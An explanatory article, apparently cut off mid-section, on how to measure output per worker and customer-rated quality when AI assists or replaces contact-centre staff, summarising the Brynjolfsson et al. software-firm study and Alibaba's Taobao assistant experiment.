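# Augmenting or replacing service workers with AI: measuring output per worker and customer-rated quality

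## How service work is measured and how AI enters it

Customer service is the work of helping people who have bought something, or are about to, with problems such as a refund, a lost password, a late parcel or a payroll error. Large organisations usually concentrate this work in contact centres, where workers deal with customers by telephone, chat or e-mail. Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba, had about 38,000 service workers in 2024 and handled up to a million chats a day, according to Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum put workers' salaries at 60 to 70 percent of a typical centre's operating costs in *Telephone Call Centers*, a 2003 survey of the field.

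An organisation can use AI to help service workers answer customers, or to answer customers in the workers' place. Either way, it hopes to solve more problems per hour of paid labour, but its customers may end up worse served. Most of the usual measures of whether service has worsened are easier to misread than they seem.

### A support contact from start to finish

A customer who phones a company usually reaches an automated system first. In an example from Gans and colleagues, an airline customer who only wants to know whether a flight is on time can get the answer from an automated menu and hang up. They reported that at many banks about 80 percent of calls ended in the menu. Callers who want a person go on to a switch, which picks a worker by language, skill and availability. If no suitable worker is free, the caller waits in a queue, and some callers give up. The worker talks to the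 customer while looking up and changing records, and often has work to finish after the call, such as processing an order. A worker who cannot solve the problem transfers the call, and a customer whose problem persists may call again.

Chat support works in much the same way, with a chatbot in place of the menu. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the process on Taobao in early 2024. A chatbot looked up the customer's orders and offered solutions from a fixed set. Customers who still needed help could switch to a worker in the same chat window. The worker had a panel with the customer's order history and a searchable library of standard replies. When the chat closed, Taobao invited the customer to rate it from one to five.

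So workers handle only the problems that the menu or chatbot didn't resolve, which are never a fair sample of customers' problems. A better chatbot changes the case mix, meaning the proportions of easy and hard contacts that reach a worker, and can make a whole department look slower even though nobody in it is working any worse.

### Three arrangements of worker and AI

In assistance, or augmentation, the AI suggests replies or solutions to a worker, who decides what the customer receives. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied one such tool, which a software firm introduced mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. During chats, it showed workers suggested replies and links to the firm's technical documents, but it showed nothing when it had too little training data for the situation. The assistant that Alibaba tested in January and February 2024 diagnosed the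 customer's problem and proposed a solution. Workers could send the diagnosis or the solution with one click, edit it first, or ignore it.

In supervised automation, a worker watches and can take over from an AI agent, which is software that converses with the customer and carries out service steps itself. Alibaba tried a version of this in August 2024. It sent standardised problems, less than 10 percent of incoming chats, to the AI agent, and a worker remained responsible for each of these chats. Workers could follow the conversations on a dedicated screen. Because they were also serving other customers, a monitoring algorithm flagged chats that seemed likely to fail and passed them to the worker. Workers could also step in before the algorithm flagged a chat. An escalation is any transfer of a contact from an AI agent to a worker, whether a person or the algorithm starts it.

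Under full automation, or replacement, an AI agent handles the contact with no worker assigned to it. The customer may still be able to ask for a person, but may then have to queue for someone who has not followed the conversation.

The meaning of "output per worker" depends on how the work is divided between workers and AI. When AI only assists, a worker handles every contact, so output is simple to count. In supervised automation, a worker gets credit for chats in which the AI agent may have written every message. Alibaba, for example, paid its workers by volume for standardised chats, whether or not the AI agent had completed them. In full automation, no worker handles the contacts that the AI agent completes, so the sensible measure is the number of problems solved across the whole operation divided by the hours worked by everyone employed in it, including those who handle escalations.

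### Output: handle time, contacts and resolutions

Average handle time is the mean time from the start to the end of a contact. For telephone calls, Gans and colleagues divide it into talking, time on hold during the call, and wrapping up. Contacts per hour is the number of contacts a worker completes. On the telephone, a worker serves one customer at a time, so average handle time limits contacts per hour. If calls average six minutes, a worker can complete at most ten an hour.

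Chat loosens that link because a worker can help another customer while waiting for a reply. Workers in Alibaba's two experiments had an average of 2.68 chats open at once in one and 3.14 in the other. In the early 2024 experiment, the average chat lasted just under eight minutes, and the worker was busy in other chats for about three of them. *The Co-Production of Service* (2020), which models a telecommunications company's message-based service, points out that serving several customers at once changes the pace of each conversation, and therefore its length.

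For a worker who is kept busy, the relation is roughly

contacts per hour = chats open at once × 60 ÷ average handle time in minutes.

A worker who handles two chats at once, each lasting 40 minutes, completes three an hour. If the worker takes on a third chat and slower replies stretch each one to 48 minutes, the worker completes 3.75 an hour. Output rises by a quarter, but every customer spends a fifth longer in the chat. A tool can also shorten each chat without raising contacts per hour, if too few new customers arrive to fill the time it frees.

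Neither figure measures whether customers got help, so companies also keep a resolution rate, the share of contacts in which they record the customer's problem as solved. Multiplying it by contacts per hour gives resolutions per hour, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues use as their main measure of productivity. A worker who handles three contacts an hour with a resolution rate of 80 percent makes 2.4 resolutions an hour. This is a better measure than a count of contacts because workers gain nothing by rushing customers through without solving their problems. However, a large enough gain in speed will raise it even if the resolution rate falls.

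### Quality: ratings, recommendations and repeat contacts

The customer rating is the score a customer gives after a contact, usually from one to five, and companies mostly report its mean. The dissatisfaction rate is the share of rated contacts that received a one or a two. Both measures are useful because a mean above the midpoint can include many low ratings. Before Alibaba introduced its assistant, the mean rating in the experiment was 3.46, but 35 percent of the ratings were ones and twos.

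The net promoter score is based on how likely customers are to recommend a company. In the standard version, described in Bain's *Measuring Your Net Promoter Score*, customers answer on a scale from zero to ten. The score is the percentage who answer nine or ten (enthusiasts) minus the percentage who answer six or less (detractors). A company with 50 percent enthusiasts and 20 percent detractors scores 30, and so does one with 30 percent enthusiasts and no detractors, though a manager would want to treat the two very differently. The software firm in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated a similar score for each worker. It surveyed customers at random after a chat and subtracted the percentage who would not recommend the worker from the percentage who would.

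The repeat contact rate, which requires no survey, is the share of contacts after which the customer returns with the same problem within a set number of days. Ni and colleagues use three days and Wang and colleagues use seven, so their rates are not comparable even though both come from Taobao. A short window misses customers who wait a week for a refund before complaining that it never came. Windows of any length miss customers who give up or take the problem to another company. Counting every return would not solve this because satisfied customers also come back with new business, as Gans and colleagues note.

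### What the figures leave out

Most customers don't rate their service chats, and those who don't may be less satisfied than those who do. Customers rated about 15 percent of chats in one of the Alibaba experiments and 17 percent in the other. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) used chat logs from a live support service to predict how customers who left no rating would have scored it, and concluded that most of them were probably dissatisfied. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) applied a newer version of the method to 8,880 sessions, of which customers had rated only 537. Predicted satisfaction averaged 3.62 in the rated sessions and 2.91 in the rest. These are a model's estimates from transcripts, and nobody can check them for the unrated sessions, but both papers found lower predicted satisfaction among customers who left no rating.

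Bias from who answers the survey distorts the level of a rating more than a comparison between ratings. If similar customers respond with and without the AI, much of the bias cancels out. Both Alibaba studies found similar response rates in the two groups. That is reassuring, but the kinds of customers who responded could still differ. For example, an AI agent might annoy some customers enough that they answer the survey, while others get bored and leave without answering.

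Companies often decide for themselves what counts as "resolved". At the software firm, an algorithm worked out each worker's monthly resolution rate from the text of the chats and customers' later dealings with the firm. Sellers of AI agents can count resolutions more generously. Intercom counts two kinds for its AI agent, Fin, according to *Reporting metrics & attributes*. A resolution is confirmed if the customer replies with something positive, such as "that helped", and assumed if the customer leaves after the last answer without objecting or asking for a person. The session reports in Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents* also separate confirmed from implied resolutions.

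Even before AI agents, it was hard to tell from a finished chat whether the customer had been helped. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) examines customers who write a message while queuing and then nothing more once a worker picks up the chat. Some got their answer and left without a thank-you, while others had gone before the worker arrived. Across 17 companies, these ambiguous conversations averaged 22 percent of the total. At one American telecommunications company, where the researchers classified the texts, about half of them came from customers who had already left. Companies generally count all of these customers as served. It is also unclear how many of the 80 percent of bank calls that ended in an automated menu gave the customer what they needed.

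The automation rate is even more misleading. It is the share of contacts that end without a worker's involvement, whether or not the problem was solved, and companies also call it containment or deflection. Assembled, which sells software for support teams, gives an example in which an AI agent resolves 60 of 100 cases and hands 30 to workers, while the other 10 customers give up and leave. The resolution rate is 60 percent, but the containment rate is 70 percent because it includes the customers who gave up. Intercom's deflection rate even includes customers who left after reacting badly to the last answer. Its "automation rate" is narrower and counts only resolved conversations, including those it assumes were resolved. Readers can learn little from a percentage in a company announcement unless they know which definition the company used.

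These gaps can add up. For example, a company might give its chat workers a tool that drafts replies, then compare the month before with the month after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts per hour | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Resolution rate | 80% | 76% |
| Resolutions per hour | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| "Resolved" customers who return with the same problem | 10% | 25% |
| Resolutions per hour that last | 2.88 | 2.85 |
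| Mean customer rating | 4.2 | 3.9 |

Resolutions per hour have risen by 19 percent, but the number of problems that stay solved per hour has not, because more of the "resolved" customers now come back. A manager who looked only at the first figure would report a success. The share of contacts that end without a lasting solution has gone from 28 to 43 percent. Returning customers also add to the queue, so part of the extra output is repeat work that the company created. If lasting resolutions per hour had risen a little, the company would have had to weigh the labour savings against the worse service.

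### How to tell whether the AI caused a change

Comparing one month with the next gives weak evidence of a tool's effect, since tax season, a faulty product or a holiday sale can change every figure in the table. Comparing workers who have a tool with workers who lack it can also mislead, because managers may not hand tools out evenly. At the software firm, workers who later got the assistant resolved 2.0 chats an hour before it arrived, compared with 1.7 for workers who never got it.

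Random assignment deals with this by choosing at random who gets the tool. Alibaba assigned workers to groups by their ID numbers in both of its experiments. With enough workers, the two groups should be alike on average in skill, experience and everything else, so a later gap between them is due to either the tool or luck, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a gap to expect from luck alone.

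Difference-in-differences compares the change over time among workers with the tool to the change among workers without it. Suppose workers with the tool go from 2.0 to 2.5 resolutions an hour, while the others go from 1.7 to 1.9 over the same months. The first group gained 0.5 and the second gained 0.2, so the estimated effect of the tool is 0.3 resolutions an hour. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that without the tool both would have changed by the same amount. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rely on it heavily because managers chose when most workers in their data got access. In the Alibaba experiments, random assignment already makes the groups comparable, and the method mainly removes leftover differences between individual workers and days.

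Workers with a tool do not always use it, so researchers separate the effect of access from the effect of use. Suppose access cuts the average chat by 6 seconds, and workers use the suggestions in a quarter of their chats. If the tool makes no difference where they ignore it, it must save an average of about 24 seconds where they use it. Simply comparing chats with and without suggestions can mislead, because workers choose when to use them. If weaker workers or harder chats account for most of the use, the tool will look worse than it is. Dividing the effect of access by the share of chats in which workers use the tool avoids this bias, because access is assigned at random. The effect of access is usually more relevant to a company deciding whether to buy the tool, since it includes workers who will not use it.

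The last term, the non-inferiority test, concerns quality. Studies often report "no significant change" in ratings, which may only mean that they had too few ratings to detect harm, though readers tend to take it as proof that service did not suffer. A non-inferiority test requires evidence that any loss is acceptably small. The company decides in advance how large a loss it could accept, say 0.1 points on the five-point scale, and the new arrangement passes only if the data rule out a larger one. If the plausible range for the change runs from a loss of 0.04 to a gain of 0.05, the arrangement passes. If the range runs from a loss of 0.25 to a gain of 0.15, the change is still not significant, but the arrangement fails because a loss well above 0.1 points remains possible. Narrowing that range takes more rated contacts, often many more than a short pilot collects.

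## An AI assistant for technical support workers at a software firm

One of the earliest large studies of generative AI at work examined a customer service assistant rolled out in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published the final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. Their records cover about 3 million chats by 5,172 workers between September 2019 and June 2021, and 1,636 of those workers had the assistant for at least part of the period.

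The firm's customers were small and medium-sized American businesses, whose owners wrote in about problems such as payroll, taxes and locked accounts. Most of the workers were in the Philippines, and many worked for subcontractors. The average chat took about 40 minutes, most of it spent diagnosing the problem. Chats went to whichever worker was free, so workers using the assistant did not get an easier mix of cases. Workers earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for hitting targets such as chats per hour or resolution rate. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of take-home pay, so workers had a good reason to use any time they saved to take more chats.

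### Training on top workers' chats

A separate company built and sold the assistant. The company started with GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, and trained it further on past support chats, each labelled with outcomes such as whether the worker solved the problem and how long that took. It gave extra weight to chats by the software firm's top performers. Another round of training favoured replies that expressed empathy or pointed to the right technical document, and discouraged unprofessional language.

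Good support workers do many things that nobody has written down. For example, they ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis, which takes longer at first but keeps them from spending time on the wrong problem. Before the firm introduced the assistant, other workers had few chances to learn these habits. Managers reviewed a handful of each worker's chats in a weekly meeting, and often told slow workers only to be quicker. The assistant could suggest a question or a reply while the customer was still in the chat. Some of its suggestions were only pleasantries, such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", and in 30 to 40 percent of chats it made no suggestions.

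### A staggered rollout

The firm began with a pilot in August 2020, giving the assistant to a random half of about 50 workers. The researchers could later identify the 22 workers who got it, but not the control group. They instead compared the 22 with everyone who did not yet have access, which lost most of the benefit of randomising. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter and resolutions rose by 0.20 an hour. The net promoter score fell by 1.4 points, but the plausible range ran from a fall of 4.4 to a rise of 1.6, so the pilot was too small to show whether customers were worse off.

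Most of the evidence comes from the slow rollout that followed. Workers needed a three-hour online training session before they got access, only two people ran the sessions, and the firm had paid for a limited number of licences. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions so that the whole team would not be away from its customers at once. The average share of a team with access rose from 5 percent in October 2020 to about 70 percent in January 2021. For several months, people doing the same job in the same office differed in whether they had the assistant, and much of the difference was due to scheduling.

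Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this variation in a difference-in-differences regression:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + γXᵢₜ + βAIᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

y is the number of problems that worker i resolves per hour in month t. α is that worker's usual level, δ captures whatever affected everyone that month, such as tax season, and X is the worker's months of experience. AI is zero before the worker gets access and one afterwards, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. The quantity of interest is β, the change in y that comes with access.

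When the regression controls only for month and location, access to the assistant appears to add 0.47 resolutions an hour. Controlling for each worker's usual output lowers the estimate to 0.37, and also controlling for experience lowers it to 0.30. More than a third of the first estimate therefore came from stronger workers getting the assistant and from workers improving with practice.

The regression would still overstate the assistant's effect if managers had picked workers who were about to improve anyway. Chat lengths give little sign of this, as they stayed within a minute of their level just before access throughout the preceding ten weeks. The researchers also used the date when anyone on a worker's team first got access, which depends less on managers' opinions of individuals. This gave a larger effect of 0.55, mainly because the resolution rate rose by 7 points under this method.

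The ordinary regression partly compares workers who have just received the assistant with workers who have had it for months, which can bias the result if the effect changes over time. Four newer methods that avoid this gave estimates of 0.22 to 0.58 more resolutions an hour, an increase of 11 to 29 percent on a base of 1.97. Output almost certainly rose, but the headline figure of 15 percent is less precise than it looks. The increase was 14 percent in the 2023 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose numbers still circulate.

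### Output and quality

The table gives the main estimates, with 95 percent ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

| | Before access | Change with access | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolutions per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 | +0.24 to +0.37 |
| Average handle time (minutes) | 43 | −3.7 | −4.5 to −3.0 |
| Chats per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 | +0.30 to +0.43 |
| Resolution rate | 82% | +1.3 points | −0.4 to +3.0 |
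| Net promoter score | 80 | −0.1 | −1.1 to +0.9 |

Nearly all of the gain in resolutions per hour came from handling more chats. Chats per hour rose by 15 percent, from 2.4 to 2.77, while the resolution rate rose by less than 2 percent, from 0.82 to 0.833. Multiplying the two gives 1.97 resolutions an hour before access, which matches the starting figure, and 2.31 after, slightly more than the estimated 2.27. A small mismatch is expected because the firm had resolution rates for only some of the workers.

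Handle time fell by only about 9 percent, so shorter chats account for only part of the increase in volume. By the earlier formula for contacts per hour, workers had an average of 2.4 × 43 ÷ 60, or 1.72, chats open at once before access and 2.77 × 39.3 ÷ 60, or 1.81, afterwards. If workers had kept 1.72 chats open, the shorter handle time would have taken them to about 2.6 chats an hour. The rest of the increase came from workers having slightly more chats open on average. They may have handled more customers at a time or spent less time with no customer, and the averages cannot distinguish between the two.

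Beyond showing no significant change in quality, the data make it unlikely that the net promoter score fell by more than about one point or the resolution rate by more than half a point. If the firm had decided beforehand that it could tolerate a two-point loss on each measure, the assistant would have passed a non-inferiority test. The resolution rate should also reflect some cases in which customers came back with the same problem, because it is based partly on their later dealings with the firm.

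But these figures leave out much of the workforce. Subcontractors did not consistently record quality, so the resolution rate is available for only 12,295 of the 21,839 worker-months used to estimate handle time, and the net promoter score for only slightly more. If the subcontractors that kept poor records also cared less about quality, their workers may have traded more of it for speed, but nobody can check this from the data.

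### Who gained

Weaker and newer workers gained the most from the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked workers against others at the same employer on handle time, resolution rate and net promoter score, averaged the ranks over three months, and divided the workers into fifths. Access to the assistant added 0.53 resolutions an hour in the lowest fifth, a gain of 36 percent. The three middle fifths gained between 0.26 and 0.32, and the estimate for the top fifth was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Workers in their first month gained 0.71 resolutions an hour, while those with more than a year in the job gained almost nothing.

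Top workers' resolution rate and net promoter score also fell slightly. These workers may have sent adequate ready-made replies instead of writing better ones. The declines could also reflect luck, since workers who reach the top fifth after three good months will often do slightly worse in the next few, whatever tools they have. The researchers checked for this by plotting resolutions per hour for strong, middling and weak workers, and found that output rose in all three groups. That is reassuring about output, but the plot does not cover the two quality measures. The results by experience are more persuasive, because luck does not affect how long someone has been in the job. Workers with more than a year of experience also had small losses on both quality measures.

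The assistant seems to have replaced months of practice for new workers. Workers with and without it started at around 1.8 resolutions an hour. Those who never had it took eight to ten months to reach 2.5, while those who had it from the start took two months and passed 3 after five. These figures are simple averages of the workers still employed, so they would also rise if weaker workers left. The firm regarded anyone with more than six months in the job as very experienced, which suggests high turnover.

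### Whether top workers' practices spread

If the assistant passed on the habits of top workers, weaker workers should have started writing more like them. To test this, the researchers converted chats into numbers that represent meaning and style, then scored the chats' similarity from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (same meaning). For example, "Can you help me with logging in?" and "Why is my login not working?" score 0.68. The similarity between the top and bottom fifths of workers was 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it. Weaker workers also changed their writing more than top workers did.

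This is consistent with good practice spreading from more skilled to less skilled workers. But the score would also rise if everyone pasted in the same polite phrases, and it can change when customers' problems change. The researchers call the evidence suggestive.

The time workers saved depended on how common the problem was. Chats about the most common topics, payroll and taxes and account access, make up half of the total and became about 10 percent shorter. Chats about moderately rare topics became 14 percent shorter, and those about the rarest topics became 11 percent shorter. Suggestions add little on common problems because even a new worker knows how to reset a password, while for very unusual problems the assistant had few past chats to draw on. Among topics that were equally common across the firm, workers saved more time on those they had seldom handled themselves. Borrowing knowledge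 from colleagues would produce this pattern, but using stock phrases would not obviously do so.

Workers' English improved as well. Google's Gemini model graded how much their messages read like a native speaker's on a five-point scale. Scores rose by 0.25 for workers in the Philippines and 0.16 for those in the United States, from averages already above 4.5.

### Whether workers learned or leaned on the tool

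On average, workers used 38 percent of the suggestions they received, counting those they retyped in very similar words. The 20 percent of workers who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month gained 0.21 resolutions an hour, and the 20 percent who followed the most gained 0.43. Following suggestions may have caused the difference, but workers who expected to benefit may also have been more willing to follow them. The gain among those who followed the fewest suggests that some workers got ideas from suggested replies they never sent.

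Use of the assistant grew over time. It started at 30 percent among workers with more than a year of experience and 37 percent among those with under three months, but the gap closed within five months. Top workers increased their use as quickly as everyone else, although their output did not rise and their quality fell somewhat. Because the assistant is trained on top workers' chats, this drop in quality could eventually make the assistant worse too. It showed no sign of decline during the study, as workers who received a later version gained about as much in their first month as those who received an early one.

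Brynjolfsson and colleagues used outages, when technical faults cut off the assistant's suggestions for a few minutes to a few hours, to test whether workers had learned anything lasting. Workers who had relied on the assistant without learning from it should have slowed down again. In the first weeks after workers got access, the estimated changes in chat length during outages were small or erratic. From about the sixth week, chats during outages were 2 to 9 minutes shorter than before the assistant arrived. The improvement was clearest among workers who had followed many suggestions from the start, and the researchers report no improvement among those who had followed few.

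The outage results are too noisy to be strong evidence on their own. The estimates jump from week to week, and overall they imply a larger time saving when the assistant was down than when it was working, probably because different sorts of chats came in during outages. In this comparison, chats were also getting shorter before workers had access to the assistant, by about two minutes over ten weeks. The firm recorded resolutions and customer scores only by month, so we can use the outages to check whether workers stayed fast, but not whether they still solved customers' problems.

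Experiments outside customer service give reason to doubt that gains from AI help last once it is removed. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes randomised experiments in which 1,222 people worked on mathematics and reading comprehension. Those who had AI help and then lost it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles and found that those who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, while those who put in more effort themselves improved more. Participants chose when to ask, so part of this may reflect who needed help. By contrast, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that some of the gain from an AI assistant carried over to an exercise without it, with no evidence of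 harm, though the exercise came immediately after the main task.

Support work may help learning more than these tasks do, because a worker who sends a suggested question sees how the customer responds and will meet similar problems for months. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that AI can teach support workers. It studied about 150 call-centre workers at a European financial company in 2023. Software analysed every call and gave the results to the workers' trainers, who had previously picked three calls to discuss. The workers' handle time fell by about 9 percent, with newer workers improving by 17 percent and longer-serving ones by 7 percent. Customer satisfaction rose slightly, at the edge of statistical significance. The workers never used the software themselves and nothing prompted them during calls,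 so they must have changed how they worked. The main weakness is that only two of the five teams received the new training, so an unrelated change in either team could have distorted the result.

Bloom and Moore (2026), in *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, registered a larger, ongoing trial of thousands of sales and support workers at a technology company. The company randomly gave some of them AI tools in 2024 and 2025. Bloom and Moore will examine whether any gains come from workers improving or from weaker workers leaving, but they have not yet posted results.

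### Customer tone, managers and staff turnover

Customers became friendlier. The researchers used a language model to score the tone of customers' messages from −1 to 1, and the average rose by 0.18 from about 0.14. Workers' own tone barely changed because it was already about as positive as it could be. Oddly, customers wrote much more warmly but were no more likely to recommend the worker. The net promoter score was already high, which left less room for improvement, and politeness in a chat may not reflect satisfaction with its outcome. A company that tracks only tone could therefore conclude that its service had improved when customers' ratings had not changed.

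Requests to speak to a manager fell by nearly a quarter, or 0.9 percentage points from an average of 3.8 percent of chats. The decline seems to have been largest for less skilled and less experienced workers, though those estimates are imprecise. The researchers had no data on how many of these requests led to a transfer.

Workers with the assistant were also less likely to leave. Among those with under six months in the job, the departure rate fell by about 10 percentage points from 25 percent. Brynjolfsson told Stanford's business school that the reason is not known for sure, but he guessed that people prefer a job in which customers like them and they can solve problems faster.

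The evidence on workers leaving is weaker than the evidence on output. A worker leaves only once, so the regression cannot compare people with their own earlier records, and managers may have given the assistant to those they expected to stay. The measure also looks doubtful. It is supposed to be the share of workers who leave in a given month, but it averages 29 percent across 17,902 worker-months, or about one departure for every worker in the comparison. It may therefore count people who were still employed when the data ended.

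### How far the results reach

All of this evidence comes from one firm with a fairly stable product. Old chats are a good guide to new problems when the software and its faults change slowly, but an assistant trained on those chats could recommend outdated fixes after a major redesign. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) examined three workplace experiments with AI and found gains in all of them, but who benefited differed between them, so the large advantage for novices may not carry over to other jobs.

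The results may not apply to newer assistants. This one used GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models, and it made no suggestions in about a third of chats. Top workers might learn from a newer assistant, or workers of all skill levels might stop checking its replies because they are so fluent. The 2020 data cannot show which would happen. The researchers worked with the company that sold the assistant, and Brynjolfsson co-founded a business in 2021 that helps companies apply generative AI.

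The study has no data on wages, hiring or total employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the firm could have handled the same number of problems with about 12 percent fewer worker-hours, but they do not know whether it did. Better service might instead create more work by attracting customers who had avoided a slow service. Managers thought that some workers had earned higher bonuses because of the assistant. They also warned that companies commonly raise targets when too many people hit them, and workers would then have to handle more chats for the same pay.

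## An AI assistant for customer service workers at Alibaba

Alibaba ran a far larger randomised test than the software firm, whose pilot was so small that most of the evidence there rests on the timing of a rollout. From 23 January to 19 February 2024, Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 Taobao workers, chosen at random, and left the other 3,045 without it. Ni and colleagues analysed about 2.56 million chats and 390,000 customer ratings from those four weeks and the four before them.

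All the workers had less than a year's experience, and most had started four or five months earlier. They handled problems with orders customers had already placed. More than three-quarters of the chats were about refunds, and most of the rest were about shipping fees.

### Two suggested messages

Alibaba built the assistant on Qwen, its own family of language models, and trained it further on past chats, orders and customer records. At the start of a chat, the assistant wrote two short messages, a diagnosis and a proposed solution, in a box that only the worker could see. In one example, the diagnosis was that the customer had asked to exchange an unsuitable product and the seller had not yet approved the request. The proposed solution was an offer to speed up the exchange. Workers could send, edit or ignore either message.

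After the diagnosis, workers followed the same written procedures as before. These are decision trees that lead from a type of problem to the responses and remedies Alibaba allows. The assistant did not help with this stage. Workers without the assistant had the same procedures, customer records and library of standard replies.

On an average day, a worker with access used the suggestions in 29 percent of chats. The share of all chats was lower, at 21.5 percent, because workers used the suggestions less on days when they had many chats. They sent suggested messages unedited about three times as often as they edited them. About 18 percent of workers never used the assistant, and 6 percent used it in every chat. Use grew over the four weeks, so the average effect may understate what a longer test would have found. But Alibaba gave the assistant to everyone the day after the test ended, which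 removed the comparison group. By May 2024, according to Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Taobao had also deployed an AI agent that dealt with some customers directly.

### Slightly better ratings, hardly any time saved

The table gives the effects of access to the AI assistant, whether or not workers used its suggestions. The 95 percent ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

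| | Before the test | Change with access | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the issue | 36 seconds | −7.9% | −10.0% to −5.7% |
| Chat duration | 475 seconds | −1.1% | −2.1% to −0.1% |
| Mean customer rating | 3.46 | +0.042 | +0.007 to +0.077 |
| Ratings of one or two | 35% | −1.2 points | −2.2 to −0.2 |
| Repeat contacts within three days | 39% | 0.0 points | −0.4 to +0.4 |

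The assistant saved about three seconds on the diagnosis and six on the whole chat. Even instant diagnosis would have shortened the average chat by less than 8 percent, because workers needed only about half a minute to identify the issue in a chat of nearly eight minutes. Workers spend much of the remaining time on tasks such as getting a seller or another system to approve the solution. At the software firm, by contrast, diagnosis took up most of a 40-minute chat.

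There is no sign that workers with the assistant handled more chats. Ni and colleagues compared daily volumes for workers with and without it at five levels of past performance. The only statistically significant difference, and barely so, was among the weakest workers, who handled slightly fewer chats with the assistant. Saving six seconds would not let workers take many more customers, and the number of chats they get also depends on how many customers arrive.

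The gain in ratings is also small, equivalent to one customer in 24 giving one more star. The estimate of no change in repeat contacts is much more informative than most findings of "no significant effect", because it uses every chat, not only the 15 percent that customers rated. If Alibaba had decided in advance to accept a rise in repeat contacts of up to half a percentage point, the assistant would have passed a non-inferiority test.

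### The effect of using the suggestions

On days that produced ratings, access to the assistant raised the share of chats in which workers used it by 22.8 percentage points. If it changed ratings only in those chats, they must account for the whole average gain:

effect of use = effect of access ÷ rise in use = 0.042 ÷ 0.228 = 0.184 points.

The effect of use is about four times as large as the effect of access because workers used the suggestions in fewer than a quarter of these chats. The same calculation for speed, using all working days, gives a 28 percent cut in the time to identify the issue and a 4 percent cut in chat duration. These figures apply to workers who chose to use the assistant once they had it, so Alibaba would not necessarily get the same gain by making everyone else use it.

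Workers seem to have turned to the assistant in harder conditions, which would have biased a simple comparison of chats with and without suggestions. In a company survey five months later, two-thirds of the 834 workers who replied said they tended to follow the assistant at busy times, and just over half said they did so in complex cases.

The calculation assumes that the assistant has no effect on workers who never send its messages. That could be wrong, since a worker might read the diagnosis and then put it in their own words. Ni and colleagues tested the assumption on workers who had access but never used a suggestion, and found no significant effects. This is fairly convincing for the time to identify the issue, since the estimated change was close to zero and slightly in the wrong direction. It is not convincing for ratings, since the estimated gain among these workers was 0.039 points,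 almost the same as the 0.042 for everyone, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.10. The test was too imprecise to show whether ratings rose only where workers used the suggestions, so the figure of 0.184 is less reliable than the figure of 0.042.

### Why customers were happier but came back just as often

The assistant changed the conversations between workers and customers, but Ni and colleagues argue that it did not change the available remedies. Alibaba's rules on what workers could offer stayed the same throughout the test, so a worker who understood a refund problem ten seconds sooner had no more power to grant the refund. In the exchange example, the worker could only press the seller, who might not respond.

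The chat records fit this account. When workers used the assistant, they replied about 6 percent faster over the whole chat. They were 10 percent faster in the first stage, where the suggestions appeared, and 8 percent faster in the last, where no suggestions appeared. The time they spent typing did not change. Workers also sent more messages for each one they received, though part of this increase is automatic, because two ready-made messages at the start of a chat raise the count.

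Customers had less to do. They sent brief replies such as "okay" or "thank you" more often, wrote shorter messages and uploaded fewer pictures. Customers usually send a picture to prove something, such as damage to a parcel, and they have less to prove if the worker has already found the order and described the problem correctly.

Ratings and repeat contacts probably diverge partly because Taobao asks for a rating when the chat closes, before most customers can know whether the promised refund or exchange will arrive. Someone who got a quick, clear and polite answer may give four stars, then return two days later because the seller has done nothing. The rating accurately reflects how the chat went, but the repeat contact is better evidence of whether it solved the customer's problem.

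Neither measure can replace the other. Customers benefit from an easier conversation, even when the outcome is the same. But about two in five came back with the same problem within three days, with or without the assistant. Since workers handled no more chats and no fewer customers came back, the number of problems that stayed solved per hour of work can hardly have changed. To raise that number, Alibaba would probably have had to change something outside the chat, such as what workers could approve without the seller.

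### Weaker workers gained and top workers lost

Ni and colleagues divided the workers into fifths by their average customer rating in the month before the test. The lowest-rated fifth used the assistant most, in 39 percent of chats, and the highest-rated fifth used it least, in 18 percent.

Access to the assistant cut the time to identify the issue for every fifth of workers, by between 4 and 12 percent. Whole chats became significantly shorter only in the lowest fifth, by 5.9 percent, and the middle fifth, by 2.3 percent. The effect on ratings varied far more between fifths. In the lowest fifth, access raised ratings by an estimated 0.812 points, and the share of ratings that were ones or twos fell by 21.5 percentage points. Ratings rose by 0.185 points in the second fifth and 0.076 in the third, showed no clear change in the fourth, and fell by 0.283 in the top fifth. The repeat contact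 rate also rose by 0.9 percentage points in the top fifth, with no significant change in the others.

The results followed a similar pattern at the software firm, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggested that top workers had come to rely on ready-made replies. Ni and colleagues propose instead that Alibaba's assistant disrupted how top workers divided their attention between chats.

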